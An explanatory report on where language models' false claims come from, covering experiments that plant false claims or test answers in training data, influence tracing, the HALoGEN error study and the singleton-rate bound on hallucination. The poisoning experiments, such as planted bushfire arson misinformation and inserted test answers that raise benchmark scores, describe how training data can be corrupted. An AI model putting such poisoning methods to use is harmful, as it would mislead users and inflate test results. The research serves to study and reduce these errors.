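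Researchers added texts about invented people and things to a model's training data. Every 1,000 training steps, a program measured the probability the model assigned to the facts and adjusted how often the texts appeared. By the end, the 1.5-billion-parameter model correctly answered 25% of the questions about the invented facts. In another experiment, they inserted answers to test questions. Four repetitions raised the model's score on those questions by about 1 percentage point, and 144 raised it by 19. A false claim on a handful of pages might similarly have little effect on a model, though invented facts and test answers have fewer competing documents than most claims do.

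Running ten experiments together could distort their results, because the texts added for one might affect another. Bordt and Pawelczyk developed a test for such interactions that trains an existing checkpoint further on the changed text. They found the interactions negligible. The run also reproduced the results of five earlier studies.

Inserting text into training data shows how it affects a new model, but not where an existing model got a claim. To find the source, researchers have to remove or replace documents. Nadkarni and colleagues used a word search to find training documents for questions that OLMo 2 7B had just learned to answer from MMLU, a general-knowledge test. When they replaced those documents and repeated that stretch of training, accuracy on the questions fell from 84.8% to 46.8%, still well above the 26.9% from always picking the most common answer. The word search had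 therefore found many documents that helped the model learn the answers, even though it didn't measure influence. The researchers repeated each run several times because even identical runs gave slightly different models.

### Training a model to name its sources

Mo, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *DebugLM*, built tracing into the model. They gave each of five training datasets its own tag and trained two 8-billion-parameter models on every example twice, once normally and once with a trigger word in the question and the dataset's tag after the answer. When a developer adds the trigger word to a question, the model answers and then outputs a dataset's tag.

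The tag was right about 96% of the time on new questions. A separate small classifier, trained to guess the dataset from the text, was right slightly more often (98%). It did worse when answers were cut to a single letter, because there was little text left to classify.

The tags cover datasets for instruction training, not the billions of documents in a pretraining corpus, and developers cannot add them to a finished model. They would be of limited use in tracing a false claim about Norvale, because a single dataset can contain both the directory and the correction. The models were also never trained to say that an answer had no source, so they would presumably name a dataset for a fabricated claim too.

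### Presence, association and cause

| Method | What it needs | What it can establish | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact matching | The corpus, indexed | Presence of the words in the training text | Matches corrections and misses paraphrases |
| Counting names together | The corpus, indexed | Association between two names | Ignores what the text says about them |
| Influence estimates | The corpus and the model's weights | An estimate of cause | Rests on rough approximations, and spreads a shared cause over many documents |
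| Controlled insertion or removal | New training runs | Cause, for the text that changed | May not carry over to other models or mixtures of text |
| Source tags | Special training from the start | A prediction of the dataset | Names a dataset even if the answer has no source |

For a claim made by an open model, it makes sense to start with the methods that take less compute than retraining. A search of the training data takes seconds, and influence estimates can add documents that never state the claim. The documents found by both methods are then candidates for removal before the model is retrained.

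## What share of false claims traces to bad data?

Nobody has measured the overall share. Ravichander and colleagues came closest with HALoGEN, the benchmark that introduced Type A, B and C errors. They searched training text for the sources of five kinds of false claim. They found almost no source for invented meetings between historical figures, but they found up to 72% of the names of invented software packages in the text they searched.

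### What HALoGEN tested

HALoGEN has 10,923 prompts in nine tasks. Software splits each answer into claims, such as one package name or one fact about a person, and checks each against a fixed source. The last column gives the number of false or unsupported claims made by OLMo 7B, one of the 14 models tested.

| Task | How the benchmark checks the answer | False claims by OLMo 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Write a program that uses software packages | Python's package index | 149 |
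| Summarise a news story | A language model compares the summary with the story | 644 |
| Simplify a passage | A language model compares the two versions | 439 |
| Write a person's biography | A checker built for biographies | 6,461 |
| Find scientific references for a false claim | A database of papers | 2,753 |
| Describe a meeting between two people who never lived at the same time | A language model checks whether the answer confirms the meeting | 1,256 |
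| Answer yes or no and justify it (prime numbers, senators, flights) | Known answers | 4,943 |
| Count and list names that contain, start or end with a letter | Known answers | 7,019 |
| List more such names than exist | Known answers | 5,564 |

The 14 models gave about 150,000 answers. Even GPT-4's error rate ranged from 4% for claims about packages to 86% on the yes-or-no task. These models date from 2024 or earlier, so newer ones probably make fewer errors.

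Ravichander and colleagues traced errors about packages, meetings and senators, and errors in summaries and simplified passages. They did not trace errors in biographies or scientific references, where OLMo made 9,214 false claims, compared with 149 about packages. The two tasks about letters in names account for 43% of OLMo's errors, and bad training data is unlikely to explain those errors. For example, when asked which months start with "i", OLMo listed January, April, July and October.

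The researchers also chose the mix of tasks and wrote several of them to provoke errors. Even if they had traced every false claim, they would have measured the share due to bad data only for HALoGEN's questions, which differ from what people usually ask chatbots.

### Software packages

For eight models, the researchers listed the distinct package names that did not exist in Python's index and searched for them in a corpus.

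| Model | Text searched | Invented names | Found in the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 7B | Dolma | 73 | 28 (38%) |
| Llama 2 7B | C4 | 53 | 23 (43%) |
| Llama 2 13B | C4 | 58 | 26 (45%) |
| Llama 2 70B | C4 | 61 | 31 (51%) |
| Llama 3 8B | C4 | 30 | 18 (60%) |
| Llama 3 70B | C4 | 29 | 21 (72%) |
| GPT-3.5 | OpenWebText | 38 | 16 (42%) |
| GPT-4 | OpenWebText | 25 | 13 (52%) |

Only OLMo's row uses the model's own training data, so the other percentages could be too high or too low.

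The samples are also small. Llama 3 70B had 21 matches among 29 names, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 54% to 85%. OLMo's interval is about 28% to 50%. The table counts each name once, however often the model used it. Llama 3 70B made 100 false imports, so the share of them that match the corpus could differ from 72%.

A match on a name is weak evidence that the model learned the error from the matching text. Two of the names were "container" and "my_class", which a model could easily make up from common programming conventions. Ravichander and colleagues do not report how often plausible names that no model invented also appear in the corpus. Without that comparison, we can't tell how many of the matches are coincidences.

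The researchers then read matching documents for five names per model and found these explanations:

- The name belonged to a file in the programmer's own project.
- The package exists, but the index lists it under another name.
- The package is obsolete.
- The name belonged to a class or function inside another package.
- The program was in a language other than Python.

All of these documents may have been correct when they were written. Under the second explanation, the model may have been right too. For example, "rest_framework" is the correct name to import for a popular web toolkit, but HALoGEN counted it as invented because the index lists the toolkit as "djangorestframework".

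Ravichander and colleagues do not say how common each explanation was, so the range of 38% to 72% measures only how often the names occur in the searched text. The share that came from erroneous documents could be far smaller.

### Meetings, senators and rewritten text

The historical prompts are questions about a "famous meeting" that could not have happened. In one answer, Falcon 40B wrote that the comedian Joan Rivers met Irene Stefani in the early 1960s, when both were writing for a television show. Stefani was an Italian nun who died in 1930, before Rivers was born.

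The researchers took 100 invented meetings from each of three models (OLMo, Llama 2 13B and Llama 3 8B) and looked for documents that named both people. They counted any such document as a Type B match, even if it didn't mention a meeting, and still found very few. The scarcity of matches is good evidence that the models did not learn about these meetings from documents. The idea of a meeting came from the prompt, and the models supplied the details.

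The senator prompts asked whether a given state had ever had a senator who attended a given college. The correct answer was always no, so a model that said yes had to name a senator and imply the wrong college. Ravichander and colleagues examined 500 cases for six models. They counted an error as Type A if the corpus contained a Wikipedia article with the senator's real college. C4, their stand-in for the Llama models' data, often contained one.

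The test for Type B was stricter. The senator and the wrong college had to appear together, and some of a sample of ten documents had to support the false claim. A sample that small could easily miss a rare false page, so the test may undercount Type B errors. The presence of the right article also doesn't explain why the model got the answer wrong.

In summaries, 83% of the errors by the better models came from misreading the supplied text. Another 17 errors added outside information, and 11 of those came from OLMo. The researchers then examined 50 more of OLMo's errors and found that 46% added outside information. They searched the training data for the added facts that could be checked, reading ten relevant documents for each, but found no source.

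Researchers examined 100 unsupported statements from simplified passages. About half added new information, and about half replaced one fact with another. Of the 49 statements with a searchable term, 65% had a term that appeared in the training data. This is weak evidence that bad data was the cause, because a corpus of billions of documents contains most ordinary terms, whether or not any document makes the false claim.

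We can't average these results because the researchers counted matches differently for each task. A package matched if its name appeared anywhere, while a senator's wrong college matched only if a document supported it.

### One hundred false answers under two rules

Suppose a model gives 100 false answers, and we can find and read every relevant document in its corpus. This hypothetical table sorts the answers by what we find, then uses two rules to count those due to bad data. The broad rule counts every answer with matching text. The narrow rule counts an answer only if a document makes the false claim and no document gives the correct fact.

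| What the corpus contains | False answers | Broad rule | Narrow rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the false claim | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| The false claim and the correct fact | 30 | 30 | 0 |
| True text that the model took out of context | 15 | 15 | 0 |
| Only the correct fact | 25 | 0 | 0 |
| Neither | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| Total due to bad data | 100 | 55 | 10 |

The same search gives 55% or 10%. If we split the blame equally when the corpus contains both the false claim and the correct fact, we get 25%.

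Under HALoGEN's scheme, 55 of these answers would be Type A, 55 Type B and 20 Type C. The counts add up to 130 because 30 answers are both Type A and Type B. So 55% of errors can be Type A while 55% are also Type B, and neither percentage measures the share of errors that would disappear if developers cleaned the data.

The result also depends on what counts as a hallucination. *HalluLens* (2025), another benchmark, does not count an answer as a hallucination if any part of the training data supports it. Under that definition, the answers in the first two rows would not be hallucinations, even if they were false.

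The share also depends on the mix of questions. In HALoGEN, about 38% of OLMo's invented packages had a match, but almost none of its invented meetings did. If a model's errors were split evenly between packages and meetings, the matched share would be about 19%, and if 80% were about packages, it would be about 31%. The model would be the same in both cases, so a percentage for "language models" would mostly reflect the choice of questions.

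### From matches to causes

Counting matches between false answers and documents doesn't show how many of those answers the documents caused. Some matches, like the 45% in Gracia's test of legal texts, may come from guessing.

A better definition of the share due to bad data is the proportion of false answers that would disappear if the model were trained without the bad documents. If r₁ is the rate of false answers with those documents and r₀ is the rate without them, the share is (r₁ − r₀) / r₁.

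*Misinformation Without Triggers* (Tian and Rizoiu, 2026) provides data for this calculation. Facebook posts about Australia's 2019–20 bushfires claimed that police in New South Wales had arrested more than 180 people for arson. Police had taken legal action against 183 people over the fires, but had charged only 24 of them over deliberately lit fires. Tian and Rizoiu further trained copies of a Qwen3.5 model on the false posts, corrected versions of the posts, or neutral text. They gave each model 12 prompts, such as requests for a public briefing on the fires, and repeated the experiment three times.

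| Training text | Answers that claimed arson arrests |
|---|---|
| False posts | 15 of 36 |
| Corrected posts | 3 of 36 |
| Neutral text | 1 of 36 |

Compared with neutral text, the share due to the false posts is (15 − 1) / 15, or 93%. Compared with corrected posts, it is (15 − 3) / 15, or 80%. The share therefore depends on the baseline, even in a controlled experiment. The counts are also small, and ranged from 2 to 8 of 12 answers across the three runs with false posts. But most of the prompts did not mention arson, so the claim came mainly from the training.

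These shares apply to one planted story. Claims that models make in ordinary use often have overlapping causes, so removing one cause at a time can mislead. If either of two directories is enough to make a model call Mark Dunne the chief executive of Norvale Pumps, the model will keep making the error until both are removed.

The shares can also add up to more than 100%. Suppose deleting false pages would correct 40 of a model's 100 false answers, and repeating the correct pages more often would correct 70. The total is 110 because at least 10 answers could be corrected either way. Both figures can be right, so even if 40% of errors come from false pages, another cause can account for more than the remaining 60%.

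Bad data can also cause errors that appear in no training document. In another experiment, Tian and Rizoiu trained models on false statements such as "The capital of France is Berlin". They then used each model's yes-or-no answers to pick a country's capital from eight cities. With Gemma 2 9B, this method picked the correct city 88.1% of the time after training on true statements and 61.7% after training on false ones, a fall of 26.4 percentage points. Picks of the planted false capital rose by only 10.3 points. The other 16 points went to cities that the false statements had not named as that country's capital, so a search of the training data for those errors would find no source.

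Models can also make more errors than their data contains. *From Architecture to Output* (2026) cites a 2022 finding that conversational models amplify the hallucinations in their training data. It is unclear whether to attribute the extra errors to the data or the model, since cleaner data and a better training method might each prevent them.

### Later work on newer models

No published study seems to have repeated HALoGEN's tracing on OLMo 2 or OLMo 3, although both models' training data is public. A study of OLMo 3 would need to search more than the web pages in its training data. According to Ettinger and colleagues, code makes up 10% of the tokens in the model's later 100-billion-token training stage, and many of the invented package names might appear there.

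Ye, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *LUMOS*, wrote multiple-choice questions from passages in OLMo 2's training data and tested the models with 7, 13 and 32 billion parameters. The smallest answered 70% to 76% correctly and the largest 80% to 83%, so the models got 17% to 30% wrong even though the answers were in their training data.

These would be Type A errors. Some could also be Type B, because Ye and colleagues did not search for documents that gave a wrong answer. They also took the correct answers from the passages, so if a passage was wrong, a model that had learned the passage's error would be marked correct. The study measures how often models fail on facts in their data, and it can't show what share of false claims comes from bad data.

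Researchers can't check the training data of closed models, but they can test whether a model has stored a fact. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (*Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, 2026) gave 13 models the Wikipedia text that precedes a fact and asked them to supply the fact. The researchers counted a fact as stored if the model was right more than half the time. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 had stored 95% to 98% of 2,150 facts. But without reasoning first, they could not reliably answer differently worded questions about 25% to 33% of them.

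On these facts, missing data explains few of the strongest models' errors. False data probably explains few as well, though Calderon and colleagues didn't test this. They also chose facts that don't change and have one clear answer, which excludes many of the subjects on which training documents conflict.

*Why and How LLMs Hallucinate* (2025) tested the original OLMo 7B on HALoGEN prompts. It looked for the words in a prompt that triggered a false statement, then counted how often they occurred together with the false statement's words in Dolma, the model's training corpus. The more often they did, the more reliably the prompt words reproduced the error (a correlation of 0.72).

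Such an association can come from accurate documents. In one example, a description of a singer mentions that he has never watched *The Lion King*, and the model names Elton John, who wrote music for the film. The right answer was Elvis Crespo. Accurate pages about the film could have produced this error, in which case deleting false pages would not prevent it. Under the broad rule, the error could still be attributed to the data.

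Some false claims may come from text that the model wrote itself. During reinforcement learning, many models write out their reasoning before answering, and developers reward only the final answer, so a false statement in the reasoning is rewarded whenever the answer is correct. *LLMs Memorize Their Own Hallucinations During Post-Training* (Atmakuru and Goyal, 2026) found that 25% to 55% of the sentences in this reasoning contained a false claim when the questions tested knowledge.

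They tested whether six models, including OLMo 3 7B Think, later picked these statements in multiple-choice questions. The rate at which models picked them rose by an average of 4.83 percentage points for statements that training had rewarded and 0.17 points for similar statements that it had not rewarded. The rate rose almost as much for statements that the model had retracted in its reasoning as for the others. Models pick a false option more easily than they volunteer it, so these results don't show how often users would see the claims. But if a search of the pretraining corpus found no source for such a claim, the claim could be classed as Type C even though later training had strengthened it.

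### Removing the suspect documents

The most direct way to measure the share is to remove the suspect documents, retrain the model and count how many false claims disappear. *Contrastive Error Attribution for Finetuned Language Models* (2022) did this with a BART-large model fine-tuned to summarise New York Times articles. Some of the training summaries named people not mentioned in the articles, and the model had learned to do the same.

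The researchers used 20 of the model's summaries that contained invented names to score the training examples by how much each seemed to contribute to the error. After they removed the examples this method identified and retrained the model, invented names fell by 30% to 70%. An automatic name detector counted the errors, but it missed some of the faulty training examples that the method had found.

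This is causal evidence that bad examples produced a large part of one kind of error. But the model had learned the task from a relatively small set of examples, so researchers can remove the bad ones and retrain it with little compute. In summarisation, each training example shows the model what to do, so a faulty summary teaches the mistake directly. A false sentence in a pretraining corpus is only one of many influences on the model, because it learns from many other documents too.

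No study seems to have removed bad data from a pretraining corpus and retrained the model to see which of its existing false claims disappear. *DATE-LM* removed errors that researchers had planted, and Nadkarni and colleagues replaced documents that supported true facts. A study of existing errors would also need a second model, retrained after removing the same number of unrelated documents, because retraining changes some answers by itself and researchers could mistake those changes for the effect of removing bad data.

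## Would perfectly accurate training data stop false claims?

No developer seems to have trained a large model on a corpus without false statements, so the evidence on what would happen comes from mathematics and small experiments. Both suggest that such a model would still make false claims, mostly about subjects that its training text barely covers.

### Facts that appear only once

In *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, Kalai and Vempala (2024) assume training data better than any real corpus, in which every document is true, contains at most one fact, and describes a world that never changes. They then consider arbitrary facts, which no rule can predict. A model can learn from examples how to tell which of two numbers is larger, but it can't infer what Alexa Wilkins had for lunch last Tuesday from documents that don't state it.

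Kalai and colleagues extend the argument to models that answer questions and can say "I don't know". Their main example is birthdays. The key quantity is the singleton rate, which is the number of facts that appear exactly once in the training data divided by the total number of statements. If ten sentences give birthdays, five of them Einstein's, three Marie Curie's and one each for two local councillors, the singleton rate is 2/10, or 20%.

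The singleton rate estimates how often a model will encounter a person whose birthday is not in its training data. If we remove one of the ten sentences at random, there is a 20% chance that it is about a councillor, whose birthday the other nine don't mention. A new sentence from the same source is in nearly the same position as the removed one, so about 20% of new sentences should concern someone missing from the corpus. The estimate goes back to Alan Turing and is only reliable for samples much larger than ten.

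A model whose training data lacks a person's birthday can guess or decline to answer. The table compares two models that correctly give every birthday in their training data and differ only on the 20% of birthdays missing from it. The comparison assumes that the text always states a date and never describes one as unknown.

| | Gives each of 365 dates the same probability | Says "I don't know" 99% of the time |
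|---|---|---|
| Training loss on a missing birthday | 5.9 | 10.5 |
| False answers, as a share of all questions | 19.9% | 0.2% |

The model that declines to answer makes far fewer false claims but predicts the text worse, so pretraining favors guessing even though every sentence in the corpus is true.

### The bound and its conditions

For arbitrary facts, Kalai and colleagues prove that, with a probability of at least 99%,

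error rate ≥ sr − 2/E − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Here sr is the singleton rate, N is the number of training examples, and E is the smallest number of possible wrong answers to any question, which is 364 for birthdays. The last term, δ, measures miscalibration. It is the difference between how often answers that the model rates as more probable than 1/E appear in the training text and how often they appear in the model's own output. In the table, δ is zero for the model that guesses. For the model that declines, δ is about 20%, which cancels the singleton rate and leaves a bound of about zero.

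The proof also assumes that the correct answers are random and independent of one another, and that each can be written in only one way. Kalai and colleagues expect more errors when a fact can be written in several ways.

They summarise the result as follows: if 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once, a base model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. That is a good approximation only when the number of training examples, N, is very large and the miscalibration, δ, is small. With no miscalibration, the formula gives a minimum error rate of about 8% for a million examples and about 19% for ten billion.

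δ should be small after pretraining. If it were large, the model could lower its loss just by scaling the probabilities of its more likely answers up or down, and a well-trained model should already have made such an easy improvement. For example, GPT-4's probabilities on multiple-choice questions were well calibrated before reinforcement learning.

Kalai and colleagues also describe a calibrated method whose error rate is at most about the singleton rate. A model trained on true data therefore need not make many more errors on arbitrary facts than the bound requires.

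### How a model can avoid guessing

A model can avoid the errors in the theorem by saying "I don't know". It could also memorise the corpus and only repeat documents from it, which would produce no false statements if the corpus had none, but such a model would be useless for predicting new text. A developer could also build a system that answers a fixed list of questions from a database, does sums with a calculator and declines everything else. In their summary of the paper, Kalai and colleagues therefore reject the claim that hallucinations are inevitable.

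The theorem describes models after pretraining, and developers can use post-training to teach a model to decline to answer. Kalai and colleagues argue that common tests discourage this. Of the ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine marked answers right or wrong and gave no credit for "I don't know". Under that scoring, a model that is 10% sure of an answer gains a tenth of a point on average by guessing and nothing by declining. They propose deducting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer, so that guessing raises the expected score only when the model's confidence is above t. At t = 0.9, the deduction would be nine points.

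The version published in Nature, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), also gives accuracy-based tests as a cause of false claims. Its scoring argument is sound, but its survey of benchmarks doesn't show how many of any model's errors the tests caused.

### Errors the theorem does not explain

Kalai and Vempala find no statistical reason for a model to make mistakes about facts that appear more than once in its training data, or about facts that follow a rule. Even a paper that nobody cites usually appears more than once, on its author's CV and in several indexes, yet chatbots are notorious for inventing references. Kalai and Vempala suggest limited model capacity as one possible cause.

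A model's design can also cause errors that cleaning the data would not prevent. Kalai and colleagues give the example of an old type of model that predicts each word from the previous two. It cannot correctly complete both "She lost it and was completely out of" and "He lost it and was completely out of", because both end in "out of". If the two sentences are equally common, it will be wrong at least half the time. DeepSeek-V3 answered "2" or "3" in ten attempts to count the Ds in "DEEPSEEK", while DeepSeek-R1, which reasons before answering, spelled the word out and correctly counted one D.

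Models also get questions wrong when they have learned the relevant facts. Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, wrote descriptions that fitted two similar scientists, then added one fact that ruled out one of them. Models from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and DeepSeek chose the wrong scientist in 2.5% to 37.2% of cases, depending on the model and its reasoning setting. The models made many of these errors even though they correctly answered separate questions about the deciding facts.

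Hu and colleagues attribute this to common associations in the training text. For example, a model may name Einstein when asked which of two physicists did *not* formulate special relativity, because many pages connect him with the theory. Those pages can all be accurate. But the researchers designed the questions to provoke this mistake, and their mathematical model assumes that the details in the prompt don't change the model's preference between the two names. The study is therefore good evidence that such errors exist, but weaker evidence about their cause.

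### Experiments on true text

Two studies trained models on data that was accurate by design. *How do language models learn facts?* (Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues, 2025) trained small models from scratch on biographies of invented people. Each person had a fixed birth date, birthplace, university, field of study, employer and home city, which the biographies never contradicted.

The researchers then tested the models on people who were not in the training data. A model can do no better for these people than follow the overall pattern, so if 3% of people work for a company, it should give that company a probability of 3%. Early in training, the models did roughly this for everyone. When they began to learn about individuals, they also started giving confident but wrong details about people they had not been trained on.

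These errors go beyond what the theorem requires, because a calibrated model would have spread its guesses more evenly. The models were less confident about people who weren't in their training data than about people who were, so their confidence partly reflected what they knew. But they had only 44 million parameters, and nothing in the biographies showed them how to say that they didn't know.

Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested the theorem more directly by controlling how many facts appeared only once. They used 10,000 film records from IMDb to train simple models that predicted each item from the one before it. As the singleton rate rose from 0% to 100%, the share of generated records that were false rose from about 0% to about 50%. A false share below the singleton rate is consistent with the bound because miscalibration also rose.

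They then fine-tuned four language models on invented biographies and changed only how often some biographies appeared. With T5-small, repeating 5% of the biographies ten times in the last third of training cut false statements by roughly 40%. In two GPT-2 models, repetition at the end increased false statements, while repetition at the start reduced them by 8% to 10%. Two equally accurate training sets can therefore produce different error rates.

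Part of the improvement may be superficial. Miao and Kearns counted errors in text that the models wrote freely, so a model could score better by reciting the repeated biographies more often. When they instead prompted T5-small for particular facts, its accuracy was about the same as before the repetition. Kalai and Vempala, whose theorem the paper tests, reviewed it.

### When learning true facts causes errors

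Teaching a trained model new facts can also make it worse at recalling old ones. Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, studied this with PaLM 2-S, using questions and answers drawn from Wikidata:

1. They asked the model each question with ten different sets of examples in the prompt, taking its likeliest answer and 16 random samples each time.
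2. They classed a fact as unknown if none of these 170 answers was right. This applied to 36% of the facts.
3. They built fine-tuning sets of the same size with different shares of unknown facts.
4. They tested the fine-tuned models on other questions, which the models could answer only from what they had learned before.

The model learned unknown facts much more slowly than known ones, and its test accuracy fell as it learned the unknown ones. This formula fitted the results well: accuracy = 36.9 + 7.3K − 8.3U, where K and U are the shares of the fine-tuning set made up of known and unknown facts, respectively, that the model had learned.

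Accuracy fell most when all the fine-tuning facts were new to the model and training continued until it had learned every one. The model then correctly answered only 55.8% of the test questions it had reliably answered before, compared with 98.4% when it had trained on facts it already knew well. Accuracy also fell on types of question absent from the fine-tuning set, so learning where a town is could make the model worse at naming the founder of a company.

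There are several possible explanations, and more than one could be right. Gekhman and colleagues think the model learns to give answers that its existing knowledge does not support. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) describes earlier work in which the words of a newly learned answer became more probable in unrelated contexts. In experiments by Zucchet and colleagues, fine-tuning on new people quickly damaged what the models knew about the old ones, probably because the new facts overwrote stored associations.

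Gekhman and colleagues could prevent most of the damage by stopping training when accuracy on a separate set of questions peaked. The unknown facts did little harm at that point because the model had learned few of them. Removing the unknown facts also worked. In a set where half the facts were unknown, they tried replacing the answers to those facts with "I don't know". The table shows the results after full training, with the shares calculated by multiplying their figures.

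| Training answers for unknown facts | Right | Wrong | "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|
| The true answers | 38.8% | 61.2% | 0% |
| "I don't know" | 34.4% | 21.2% | 44.4% |

Training on the true answers produced almost three times as many false claims as training on "I don't know", though it also produced slightly more correct answers. The study used a single model and short factual questions, so the effects may differ in size for long answers or newer models.

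### What cleaner data could remove

This does not justify keeping false text in training data. Kalai and colleagues assume error-free data because it makes their result stronger, and they expect models trained on real, flawed data to make more errors than their lower bound. They only briefly mention that models copy errors from training text, under the heading "garbage in, garbage out", because they consider this cause obvious.

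The theorem also has little bearing on popular falsehoods. The claim that cracking one's knuckles causes arthritis appears on many pages, and so does the correct answer. Under frequency matching, correcting the pages that make the false claim would bring its probability close to zero. Accurate data would therefore help most with subjects that people often write about and often get wrong. It would also prevent the kind of harm that Alber and colleagues caused with a small amount of false medical text.

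Correcting the training data would do little to prevent false claims about the birthdays of obscure people, because no page gives a wrong date to correct. As with HALoGEN's shares, the overall effect would depend on the mix of questions users ask.

### What "perfectly accurate" would mean

Kalai and colleagues divide all plausible statements into valid ones and errors. Real sentences are harder to sort, partly because some are true only for a time. A developer could delete every sentence that is no longer true, but the model would then lose much of its knowledge of the past. Adding a date to each sentence would preserve that knowledge, but the corpus would still start to go out of date as soon as training ended, which cannot happen in the unchanging world that Kalai and Vempala assume.

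Other sentences are true only in context. Gekhman and colleagues include a question about where Benedict is, and the expected answer is Hubbard County, in Minnesota. Several other American states have a place called Benedict. Even if a corpus gave the correct location of each one, a model could still give the wrong one because the question does not say which Benedict the user means. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge a similar limit with a question about phones, where the user means landlines and the model answers about mobiles.

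Experts also disagree and change their minds. Kalai and Vempala note that scientists may come to reject what they once considered a fact. On a disputed matter such as the status of Crimea, a developer who wanted only true sentences would have to take a side or keep attributed statements from both. "Russia says that Crimea rejoined it" is true whichever side is right, but a model trained on it may learn the claim better than the attribution, just as models in the experiments by Slocum and colleagues learned claims better than the accompanying warnings.

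A corpus could therefore be free of plain mistakes, such as wrong dates and misattributed quotations, without being perfectly accurate in any stronger sense.

### The cost of removing falsehoods

Deleting whole pages also deletes the true statements on them. Gemini flagged an error in about 28% of the ClimbMix documents, and a developer who dropped them all would lose many facts that appear nowhere else. The theorem helps estimate the effect. Suppose that, of 1,000 statements, 200 cover facts that appear once, 400 cover 200 facts that appear twice each, and 400 cover widely repeated facts, so the singleton rate is 20%. If deletion removes 28% of the statements at random, about 144 of the original singletons survive, and about 81 of the facts that appeared twice now appear once. That leaves 225 singletons among 720 statements, a rate of 31%.

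The real effect could be larger or smaller. Developers could replace the deleted pages with others, or correct only the false sentence. But a model that checks facts may wrongly flag true statements about obscure subjects, which are the most likely to be singletons.

Training data may also need to mention a falsehood for a model to recognise it. Kalai and colleagues compare avoiding errors to a classification task with labelled examples of both valid statements and errors. A corpus of true sentences supplies only the valid ones. In their analysis, a statement is classed as false if the model gives it a low probability, but true statements about unfamiliar subjects also get low probabilities. Without other information, a model could not distinguish a myth missing from its training data from an obscure fact.

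Much of that information comes from pages that repeat a myth to debunk it. A filter that searches for the words of the myth would delete these pages along with those that assert it, but a perfect filter would keep them because they are accurate. Similarly, pages that describe Harry Potter as a character probably help models recognise famous fiction.

The available filtering experiments don't test for this drawback. The experiments with the summarisation model and PaLM 2-S filtered small fine-tuning sets, so their results may not carry over to pretraining. TildeOpen's developers filtered a pretraining corpus but did not measure whether the model became better or worse at recognising propaganda. To find out, researchers could train one model on a corpus with both a myth and its corrections, another with only the corrections, and a third with neither, and then ask each model questions that assume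 the myth is true.
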